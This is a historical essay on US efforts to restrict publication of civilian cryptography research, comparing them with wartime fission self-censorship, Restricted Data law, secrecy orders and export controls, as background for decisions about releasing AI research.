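# Restrictions on publishing sensitive research: the US cryptography dispute and what it suggests for AI

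## Why the US government wanted to control cryptography research

Cryptography is the study of ways to keep messages secret from outsiders and to prove who sent them. Until about 1970 the US government did nearly all of the serious American work on it, in secret. University researchers then began to publish their own results, and research on codes done outside government became known as public cryptography. From 1977 the government tried several ways to keep some of this research out of print, including secrecy orders on inventions, export law, conditions on research grants and, from 1981, a scheme under which authors voluntarily sent their papers to the National Security Agency (NSA) before publication. Because the researchers were civilians who had worked without classified material, the dispute is a useful comparison for AI research, where companies and governments now have to decide which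 findings are safe to release.

### The NSA's two tasks

The NSA reads the messages of foreign governments and protects those of the United States. The historian David Kahn called these functions signal intelligence and signal security in *Cryptology Goes Public* (1979), written for a general audience. The NSA still lists both, though it now calls the second cybersecurity.

Open research can make American communications more secure and foreign ones harder for the NSA to read, because anyone can use what is published. A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only someone who holds the key, usually a secret number, can unscramble it. If a professor publishes a strong new cipher, an American bank can use it, and so can a foreign ministry whose cables the NSA has been reading. If the professor publishes a way of breaking an existing cipher, American users learn to abandon it, but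 so do foreign users whose messages the NSA was reading through the same weakness.

The NSA itself was divided. In the mid-1970s it advised on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. According to Kahn, the agency's codebreakers wanted a cipher weak enough for them to solve when foreigners used it, while its codemakers wanted one that was truly good. The two sides compromised on a stronger scrambling step and a shorter key. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), which draws on declassified NSA documents, the NSA pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the search would have been 65,536 times shorter for a 48-bit key than for a 64-bit key, and was 256 times shorter for the 56-bit key. Admiral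 Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, later explained that the aim was to protect companies from competitors, though not from a country determined to break the code.

The NSA also kept its capabilities secret. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of lectures for new staff, Boak (1981) explained why he would not say whether the agency could break DES. A "no" would show foreign states the upper limit of its abilities, and a "yes" would show them the lower limit. This secrecy made it hard for the agency to ask researchers for restraint. Stanford Magazine reports that the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman had tried to find out which topics to avoid, but NSA staff would not tell him.

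### A discovery that fits on a page

Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie were working on a problem that had limited cryptography for centuries. In a conventional cipher, the sender and receiver use the same key, so they must first share it by some means other than the line they are trying to protect. Governments used couriers, but Diffie and Hellman (1976) pointed out in *New Directions in Cryptography* that this would not work for business, where people who have never met need to communicate immediately. The number of keys also grows quickly, because each pair of users needs its own. A network of *n* users has (*n*² − *n*)/2 possible pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 users.

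Their solution lets two people agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper hears every word. It uses remainders. "5⁶ mod 23" means: raise 5 to the sixth power, divide by 23 and keep only what is left over. With small numbers, the exchange between two people, Alice and Bob, goes like this:

1. They agree in the open on a prime number, *p* = 23, and a base, *g* = 5.
2. Alice picks a secret exponent, 6. She works out 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8 on division by 23, and sends Bob the 8.
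3. Bob picks a secret exponent, 15. He works out 5¹⁵ mod 23, which is 19, and sends Alice the 19.
4. Alice raises Bob's number to her own secret exponent: 19⁶ mod 23 = 2.
5. Bob raises Alice's number to his: 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

Both now have the number 2, which neither of them sent, and can use it as the key to an ordinary cipher. They get the same number because both calculations are equivalent to raising 5 to the power 6 × 15 and reducing the result mod 23. The eavesdropper knows 23, 5, 8 and 19. The obvious way to get the key is to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Mathematicians call this the discrete logarithm problem. It is easy with 23 because there are only 22 exponents to try.

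A large prime makes the eavesdropper's task much harder. Diffie and Hellman worked through the case of a prime 200 bits long. Alice and Bob would each need at most 400 multiplications to compute a public value or the shared key. An eavesdropper using the best method then known would need about 2¹⁰⁰ operations, or roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Diffie and Hellman acknowledged that they could not prove there was no faster method. Faster methods were later found, and in a later note on the scheme Hellman named the number field sieve as the attack of choice. Real systems therefore use far longer primes, but the exchange is unchanged.

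The same paper set out a broader idea, public-key cryptography, in which each user has two matching keys, one public and one secret. Anyone can look up a user's public key in a directory and encrypt a message with it, but only the user has the secret key needed to decrypt it. The user can also sign a message electronically with the secret key, and others can check the signature but not forge it. Diffie and Hellman described such a system but did not have a practical one. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised one in 1977, the cipher known as RSA. They offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope and received 7,000 requests, according to Stanford Magazine.

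This discovery was hard for the government to control. The working equations take up less than a page of the journal, and a patient reader can check the small example with a pencil. The method requires no rare material or special plant that inspectors could guard. The discovery also did not depend on a leak. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, had paid for part of the work, and the NSA itself accepted that the two men had seen nothing classified.

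Others had arrived at the same idea. Ralph Merkle, then a student, had worked on a different method of exchanging keys over an open line, and Hellman later wrote that Merkle deserved equal credit for inventing public-key cryptography. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's own history centre, recounts how three mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had found both the key exchange and the RSA method some years before. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997. So the NSA regarded the technique as classified when it appeared in an engineering journal, though secrecy in two governments had not stopped outsiders from finding it.

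The NSA had not recognized the value of public-key cryptography either. Boak told new staff in 1981 that the agency had studied the British idea for years without adopting it, partly because nobody could be sure that the underlying mathematical problems were hard to solve. He found public-key methods clumsy and was not ready to call them "a wave of the future". They now protect most commerce on the internet, which shows that an agency can be right that a finding matters to its own work and still badly misjudge its value to everybody else.

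### What the government feared

The fullest public statement of the government's case is *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to a National Academies report on science and national security. It records three fears: that foreign governments would adopt ciphers the NSA had difficulty breaking, that they would learn their existing ciphers were weak, and that published work would expose principles on which American codes relied.

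Boak said the NSA's main concern was that its foreign targets would learn from American research. If first-rate American mathematicians began to study cryptography, countries whose messages the agency was reading might improve their defences. He thought it possible, but less likely, that academics would publish an attack on an American system.

Foreign states had reacted in different ways to signs that their ciphers were broken. Kahn noted that Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher in 1941 after an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it. In 1960 two NSA employees defected to Moscow and named countries whose codes the agency could read, and several of those countries did not change their codes. More cautious governments replaced a cipher on suspicion alone. The fear was reasonable, but a published paper would not automatically deprive the NSA of a source.

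American codes were in danger mostly because they stayed in use for so long. Wallerstein reported that the NSA was designing equipment to stay in service until 2030, while some machines then in use dated from soon after the Second World War. The agency also liked to extend the life of old machines with small modifications, which would stop working if the open literature advanced too fast. For example, Boak (1979), in *COMSEC/SIGINT Relations*, an article in the NSA's internal magazine, described the KL-7, a cipher machine designed in 1948. The agency fielded some 25,000 of them from 1954, did not plan to retire them until 1983, and expected the last message to stay secure for another five to ten years. The 1948 design therefore had to withstand the mathematics of about 1990, which gave the agency good reason to dislike a lively research field.

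In 1979 Inman publicly warned of "a very real and critical danger" to both of the agency's tasks, in a statement preserved on an MIT lecture slide. Inside the agency the tone was calmer, and Boak, when asked about public cryptography, said he was "not overly concerned". He thought codebreaking would get harder and need more people and equipment, but said most of his codebreaking colleagues no longer expected a disaster. Inman later came to think he had overestimated the harm. He told Stanford Magazine that foreign users adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than he had expected. These are one official's recollections, and the intelligence records that could test them remain largely secret, but Bomgardner reaches a similar conclusion from inside the NSA, that the agency went on doing its job.

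### Banks, businesses and the case for open research

These fears conflicted with a commercial need for cryptography that had barely existed in the 1940s. Banks were installing cash machines, and a thief who tapped the wire to the central computer might trick a machine into paying out all its cash, on average about $20,000 by Kahn's account. IBM developed its cipher in response. Banks wanted to prevent forgery as well as keep messages secret. The Christian Science Monitor's *Protecting Assets by Cryptography* explained that it is unpleasant if a stranger reads the cheques you have written, but much worse if the stranger can write new ones on your account.

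Foreign spies were after commercial information too. Telephone companies had moved much of their long-distance traffic to microwave radio, which anyone with an aerial near the beam could pick up, and the Soviet Union was intercepting it on a large scale. Kahn mentions reports that the Soviets had listened to American grain dealers before a large purchase. The Federation of American Scientists' *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (2012) describes a presidential directive that ordered a plan for protecting private communications, with the NSA's help. The NSA soon began to worry about academics who were designing tools for that purpose.

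After an NSA employee wrote to the engineers' society that published Hellman's papers to warn of possible prosecution, Hellman made his case to Stanford's lawyer in 1977. He granted that secrecy had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but argued that computers had since spread through the economy and that weak commercial cryptography had itself become a national security threat. Wallerstein found that some in government also worried that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with business data. Strong encryption was one defence against this, so too much secrecy in research could damage the security it was meant to protect.

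In the NSA's defense, companies' need for encryption was still partly a prediction. Boak observed in 1981 that they had not rushed to buy encryption equipment, although an approved cipher had been available for years. The researchers recognized early where computing was going. By 2014 Inman agreed with them, and told Stanford Magazine that he would now want to know how quickly such systems could reach the market.

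### Why the government could not simply forbid publication

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts distrust such orders for historical reasons. Until 1695, English printers needed the approval of state or church before they could publish anything, and the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States* explains that freedom of the press came to mean, above all, freedom from that control. The best-known test is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Court held that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity and that the government had not justified this one. But in *Near v. Minnesota*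 (1931), as First Amendment Watch notes, the Court suggested that the government might block publication of the sailing dates of troop transports or the location of troops. Any harm from publishing a theorem about remainders would be less immediate and would depend on how foreign governments used it.

Officials therefore looked for other tools, many of them tied to something the researcher wanted, such as a patent or a grant. From the weakest to the strongest, the main kinds of restriction are:

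- Self-restraint: researchers decide for themselves to delay a paper or leave something out.
- Voluntary pre-publication review: authors show a manuscript to a reviewer who looks for security risks, and remain free to ignore the advice. The Public Cryptography Study Group, a committee formed in 1980, proposed this for cryptography.
- Grant conditions: researchers agree to report or hold back sensitive results in return for funding, and can avoid the duty by giving up the money.
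- Export control: anyone who passes technical data, meaning information about a controlled item, to a foreigner needs a licence, and on a broad reading publication counts as passing it.
- Secrecy orders: the government forbids an inventor to disclose what a patent application contains, under threat of a fine or prison.
- Compulsory pre-publication review: nobody may publish in a given field until an agency has seen the manuscript.
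- A legal ban on a whole category of information: the law makes the information secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, as it does for the design of nuclear weapons.

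## Information that is secret from the moment of discovery: the atomic precedent

In 1939 and 1940, American physicists persuaded one another to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Such self-restraint is the weakest of these restrictions. After the war, Congress enacted the strongest, a law that made a whole category of atomic information secret. The NSA later took an interest in a similar statute for cryptography.

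### Szilard's campaign and the refusal in Paris

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, when a neutron strikes it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938. The split releases energy, and physicists soon asked whether it also releases new neutrons. If the neutrons from each fission caused at least one more fission, the result would be a self-sustaining chain reaction, which might be used in a power station or a bomb.

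The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. He patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

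By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where Enrico Fermi was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi's answer to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled suggesting that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if uranium did emit neutrons. He wrote in the letter that a cable might follow. None came for weeks, so the Paris group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

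The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then talked Fermi into asking the journal to delay publication. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would submit papers as usual to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists promised support, and so did Niels Bohr, though he doubted that the plan would work.

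Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and his group doubted that every laboratory would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If rivals published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought that privately circulated papers would reach Germany anyway. An erroneous American news report had also made it look as if a Washington laboratory had already announced the French group's discovery. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, blamed the refusal on a letter in the *Physical Review* sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

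The Columbia group then released its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concluded that the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

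### The papers held back in 1940 and the Breit committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most in the neutral United States continued. Szilard withheld his own paper of February 1940, which calculated how a nuclear reactor might work, and persuaded the graduate student Herbert Anderson to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof. Szilard saw that this was a real sacrifice for a young physicist and suggested a fund to compensate people. The government would not take charge of censorship, and in April an admiral told Szilard that the physicists could together impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

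Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The kind of reactor they had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium more easily. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself, and carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbed few enough. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the value, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the group's administrative patron, eventually asked him to.

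In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This element was plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay publication. A few weeks later Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, published the first step of the same process in the *Physical Review*. They had been studying new elements and had not seen the connection with fission, so they did not think to withhold their results.

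Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin. That spring Breit had proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. He became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. The editors agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. He mailed each one to reviewers for comment, and they either cleared it as harmless or withheld it and showed it only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

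Within a few weeks the scheme covered American fission research, well over a year before the United States entered the war. Physicists ran it without government participation. Authors eventually got their withheld papers published. APS News (2024) describes a letter of March 1946 in which John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, forwarded the papers for printing.

### What the silence cost Germany

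Weart thought that publishing the carbon value might have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite and concluded that carbon was unsuitable. The Germans turned to heavy water but never had enough of it.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, doubt that Bothe's measurement was the real obstacle. They used modern data to recalculate the wartime results for neutron absorption, and got 3.2 millibarns for pure carbon, 4.1 for the best American graphite and 7.7 for Bothe's graphite. The difference was mostly due to boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons. American manufacturers could start from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while the German manufacturer had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940. On this view, Bothe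 was wrong about carbon but right that German graphite was impractical, and dropping it was rational.

Keeping the American figure secret probably hindered Germany less than Weart supposed. The figure would still have helped Bothe see that the fault lay in the impurities and not in carbon itself. But Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, detected the boron within months anyway, and knowing about it did not give Germany cleaner coke.

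Withholding papers could also reveal that secret work was under way. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new, non-secret research. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980), drawing on the historian David Holloway, recounts that the young Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov looked through foreign journals early in 1942 and found nothing on fission. Fermi, Szilard and the other well-known names no longer appeared. Flyorov inferred that the Americans had made the work secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb.

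### Restricted Data

From 1942 the US Army ran the bomb project in secret, and after the war Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, provided for the free circulation of basic science and allowed restrictions only on technical information. Early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee became more cautious and dropped the distinction between the two. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a single category, Restricted Data. The Senate report on the bill said the protection would be temporary, since "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over".

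Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to let private companies into nuclear power, but left this part essentially unchanged. Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of the following:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The only exception is information the government has removed from the category. By 1979 a person could face up to ten years in prison for disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The government could also ask a court to stop the disclosure in advance.

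Ordinary classification rests on a presidential order, and information becomes secret only when an authorised official decides that it should. It covers information the government owns or controls. President Carter's order of 1978 barred officials from classifying private research unless the researcher had drawn on classified material given to them, or the government had acquired rights in the work. Restricted Data, by contrast, requires no decision by anyone, which is why lawyers call it "born classified". The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives the example of an academic outside any federal research programme, whose findings would still be secret from their creation. The Atomic Energy Commission, which administered the Act until 1975, took the same view. According to its historian, Richard Hewlett, the rule reached even information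 generated "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

It is less clear that Congress meant this. Neither Act specifies whether Restricted Data includes information produced by people with no access to government data and no ties to the government. The Attorney General advised in 1947 that it probably did, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt, and Congress never added them. For years the question hardly arose, because companies that wanted the Commission's data had to accept its secrecy rules. In 1960 several firms took an interest in the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium that might fit into a small, easily hidden plant. The Commission spent about five years on a regulation for privately generated data. A Justice Department lawyer objected that Congress would surely have been explicit about so drastic a step, and New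 York City's bar association called the legal basis "fragile". The Commission shelved the regulation in 1969 and went back to negotiating secrecy agreements with companies one at a time.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The test came ten years later, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked this out by reading published material and questioning scientists. "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" was meant to show that government secrecy gave a false sense of security. In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

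The government argued that facts from public sources could become dangerous, and therefore restricted, once a writer put them together. It did not argue that Morland had stolen anything or seen classified documents. The lawyer Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that, under this theory, the government did not even have to show that anyone had classified the information.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, though he knew of no earlier American order like it. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that would take a large industry and a team of experts, but he thought the article could save a medium-sized country from "blind alleys". As an example he cited the French physicists of the late 1930s, who left a simple point about neutron multiplication out of an equation,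 which no one noticed for about a year. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, the Vietnam history that the Supreme Court had let newspapers print in 1971, because those documents concerned past events and no statute had authorised the government to suppress them. He gave most weight to the difference in risk between the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly letting it publish might help to bring about a nuclear war.

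This reasoning is weak because even a small chance of harm will justify an injunction if the feared harm is large enough, and a judge can do little to check how large the chance is. Warren himself noted that wise and patriotic experts held opposite opinions.

The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the order. Two government reports on hydrogen weapons had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of them contained all three ideas that the government called the essential secret. Warren refused in June. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports, and he held that a clerical error did not put them in the public domain. He dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles as too speculative to matter.

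By then the suit had made matters worse for the government. The government normally neither confirmed nor denied what outsiders wrote about weapon design, but to win the injunction, the Secretary of Defense had sworn that Morland's description was generally correct. In August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent a letter containing much the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers. On 15 September the government obtained an order against one of the newspapers, *The Daily Californian*. The next day *The Madison Press Connection*, which was not among the known recipients, printed the letter. The government dropped both cases on 17 September.

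An appeals court had heard the magazine's case four days earlier but never ruled on it. So the only judgment on the main questions is a preliminary one from a single trial judge. No higher court decided in this case whether Congress meant Restricted Data to cover private work, whether the First Amendment allows that, or whether a writer can create a secret by combining published facts. The government prosecuted no one, and the magazine was left with legal bills of about $250,000.

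The Department of Energy maintained that the law had worked, because two judges had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that it had not suppressed the information, and a department lawyer conceded that the threat of prosecution might be a stronger weapon than the law itself. Officials also acknowledged that merely possessing Restricted Data was not a crime. The Act punished disclosure but did not set up a body like Breit's committee to which authors could be required to submit papers before publication.

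### Why restraint worked in 1940

The 1979 injunction failed because a newspaper that nobody was watching had a copy of a letter. In 1940 far fewer people could have broken the silence. When the French made their neutron measurements in early 1939, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, which took ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source. Nearly every important American physics paper also went through Tate's office, so an editor could put newcomers in touch with Szilard's circle, and later with Breit.

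The war persuaded physicists who had resisted arguments for the plan. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. When he said this, the German army was overrunning France. Several of the physicists involved had fled fascism themselves and understood the danger without an official explaining it.

It also mattered who was asking. The Paris group might have taken the 1939 plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had proposed it. Breit was a member of the National Academy and kept in close touch with Fermi and others who understood the work. Authors could expect a competent reading and eventual credit. Breit also did not have to persuade the Paris group, as Szilard had tried to do, because the French had stopped publishing on fission when the war began.

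## Secrecy orders and export licences used against cryptographers

Congress had made the design of atomic weapons secret from the moment of discovery, but it never did the same for cryptography. When university papers on cryptography began to appear in the 1970s, officials turned to two general laws written for other purposes, one on patents and one on arms exports.

### How a secrecy order works

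A patent gives an inventor the sole right to exploit an invention for a number of years in return for a public explanation of how it works. That explanation is unpublished between the application and the grant, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep it secret. Patent Office staff show the defence agencies any application that might bear on security. If the head of an agency believes disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a public notice, states that the order is still mandatory in such cases.

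The applicant then may not publish the invention or describe it to anyone who did not already know of it. The penalty for doing so is a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it as often as it likes. An applicant who wants it lifted can petition the Patent Office, which forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. The Act also allows an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Patent Office expects only about five such petitions a year, although more than 6,000 orders are in force.

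The House Committee on Government Operations studied the system in 1980 and found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified or tested the Act against the First Amendment. An agency's opinion was final unless the agency changed it, and the defence departments had delegated that judgment to lower-ranking officials. The test was also looser than the one for classifying documents, which required an official to show that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause" damage.

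Congress had never explained why the government needed secrecy orders in peacetime. They began in 1917 as a war measure. The 1951 Act let orders run until six months after the end of the national emergency that President Truman had declared during the Korean War. That emergency formally lasted until 1978, so agencies did not have to reconsider these orders until March 1979. The number in force peaked at 6,149 at the end of 1958 and then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years.

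Some secrecy orders remained in force after there was no longer any reason for them. In 1963 the Patent Office issued one on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970. By then the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap that would have cost around $650,000 to destroy. The order on the application lasted until 1975.

Inventors could claim compensation, but the committee called this right "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. Its agencies argued that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only possible customer and did not use the invention.

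The committee thought the system was hardest on private inventors with no defence connections, whom officials called "John Does". They could publish without patent protection, or apply for a patent and risk losing control of the idea. This choice was easier for a professor than for a small company, because a professor's career depended more on papers than on patents. American law also let inventors publish first and apply within a year, when a secrecy order would come too late to prevent publication. Secrecy orders were therefore a poor way to restrict academic cryptography, since they could stop only researchers who applied for a patent before publishing.

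### Davida, Nicolai and the split inside the NSA

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, applied for such a patent in October 1977. His device produced the key for a stream cipher, in which the sender combines the message, one bit at a time, with a long sequence of bits that looks random. The receiver generates the same sequence and uses it to recover the message. A shift register can make the sequence with little hardware. It is a row of cells whose contents move along one place at each step, while a simple combination of some of them feeds back into the start. Used alone, it is easy to break, because an attacker who sees 2*n* consecutive bits from a register with *n* cells can usually work out the feedback rule by solving linear equations, and then predict every later bit. Davida added a non-linear circuit to defeat this attack.

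In the spring of 1978 the Patent Office sent Davida a secrecy order at the NSA's request. The order gave no reasons or duration and mentioned no way to appeal, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Davida and his university protested, the press took up the story, and the government withdrew the order in June. Davida later dissented from the voluntary review scheme.

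The NSA may not have had the right to request the secrecy order on Davida's invention. The House committee read the Invention Secrecy Act to mean that when one agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may request an order. It criticised the Patent Office for showing defence agencies applications in which the National Science Foundation (NSF) had an interest. The government had rights in Davida's invention under an NSF grant, according to his patent. If the committee was right, only the NSF could have requested the order, and as a science agency it had little reason to suppress the work.

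The other 1978 case involved amateurs. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that Carl Nicolai and his partners had built a cheap voice scrambler after hours in a Seattle garage, with their own money. They planned to sell it, but the secrecy order required them "in nowise to publish or disclose the invention or any material information" about it to anyone who did not already know.

A declassified NSA history from 1996 describes how the agency reached this decision. A reader quoted the passage in a comment on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2021). Nicolai's scrambler used spread spectrum, which distributes a signal over a wide band of frequencies so that outsiders have trouble picking it out. Neither the agency's research directorate nor its codemakers saw a need for secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, who ran the codemaking side, pointed out that so many unclassified systems already used spread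 spectrum that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate, which read foreign messages, considered the device dangerous and wanted a secrecy order. Inman sided with operations, choosing to "err on the side of national security".

Inman's choice resembles Judge Warren's reasoning in the hydrogen bomb case a year later, that it is safer to suppress information when unsure because disclosure cannot be undone. But Rosenblum's point was that little was left to disclose, and suppression could not change that. The inventors went to the press, and Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington took up their cause. The government lifted the order on 11 October 1978, nine days before the inventors would have lost the benefit of their American filing date in other countries. Both patents issued in 1980, which made full descriptions of the devices public.

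### An order on work done in Israel

In January 1987 the Patent Office, this time at the Army's request, put a secrecy order on an application by Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA. Shamir had moved to the Weizmann Institute in Israel, where he worked with Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige on zero-knowledge proofs. These let people prove that they know a secret without revealing any of it. A shop's terminal could use one to verify a cash card without giving a dishonest shopkeeper any information that would help in forging the card.

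In a basic version with small numbers, Peggy's secret is 10 and her public number is 23, the remainder when 10² is divided by 77.

1. Peggy picks a random number, say 5, and sends its square, 25.
2. Victor, who is checking her identity, tosses a coin.
3. On heads he asks for her random number. She sends 5, and he checks that its square is 25.
4. On tails he asks for the random number times the secret. She sends 50, and he checks that 50² leaves the same remainder on division by 77 as 25 × 23. Both leave 36.

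An impostor can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, because anyone able to answer both could work out a valid secret. Each round therefore has a 50% chance of exposing an impostor, and the chance of surviving 20 rounds is about one in a million. A real system replaces 77 with the product of two very large primes, so nobody can feasibly find the secret from the public number.

The order required the inventors to warn Americans who had learned of the method that they could go to prison for passing it on. But the inventors were Israelis who had done the work in Israel and had already lectured on it in several countries. The government withdrew the order soon after colleagues and journalists heard of it, and the NSA reportedly helped. The Army had apparently applied a routine test to the application without asking who already knew its contents.

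### How many orders are in force

Patent Office figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024, with 356 issued and 40 rescinded that year. The total was higher than in 1958. A speaker on the patent podcast *Your patent sucks* put the 2025 total at 6,543.

Few of these orders affect people like Davida. Of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, the Patent Office imposed 76 on private inventors, none of them in 2024. The NSA sponsored two of the 674, and the armed services sponsored most of the rest. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) regards orders on private inventors as constitutionally suspect because they are prior restraints on private speech. As of 2013, it knew of no such inventor who had challenged an order in court on those grounds. In the three cryptography cases, the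 government withdrew the orders because of publicity before a judge could rule.

### When a lecture could count as an arms export

Export law also affected people who had never applied for a patent. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department licensed arms exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The department's list of munitions included cipher machines alongside missiles and warships, which had made sense when nearly all buyers of cipher machines were armies and governments. The rules also covered "technical data", meaning unclassified information that someone could use to design, build or operate a listed item.

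Under the export rules, a person exported technical data by sending it abroad or by disclosing it to a foreigner inside the United States, including at a symposium. The rules exempted published information, but a footnote made whoever wanted to publish responsible for getting government approval. Read literally, the rules required a professor to get a licence from the State Department before explaining a new cipher to a class with one foreign student.

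In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to complain that it was "publishing and exporting" articles on a field the arms rules covered. He named no authors, but he listed the issues of its publications that contained Hellman's articles. According to Corrigan-Gibbs's account in Stanford Magazine (2014), Meyer suggested that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution under laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. He warned that such technologies, "uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect". Reporters at *Science* then discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

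The letter arrived shortly before an IEEE international symposium at Cornell University, where Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig were due to present their work. Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Schwartz found that neither the president's order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act applied to unclassified research on codes. A talk about algorithms might count as an export of arms under a broad reading of the export law, but he doubted that a prosecution would survive a First Amendment challenge. He concluded that the group could lawfully publish, though he noted that "at least one contrary view" existed. Hellman remembered him adding that Stanford would defend them if the government prosecuted, but could not pay their fines or go to jail for them.

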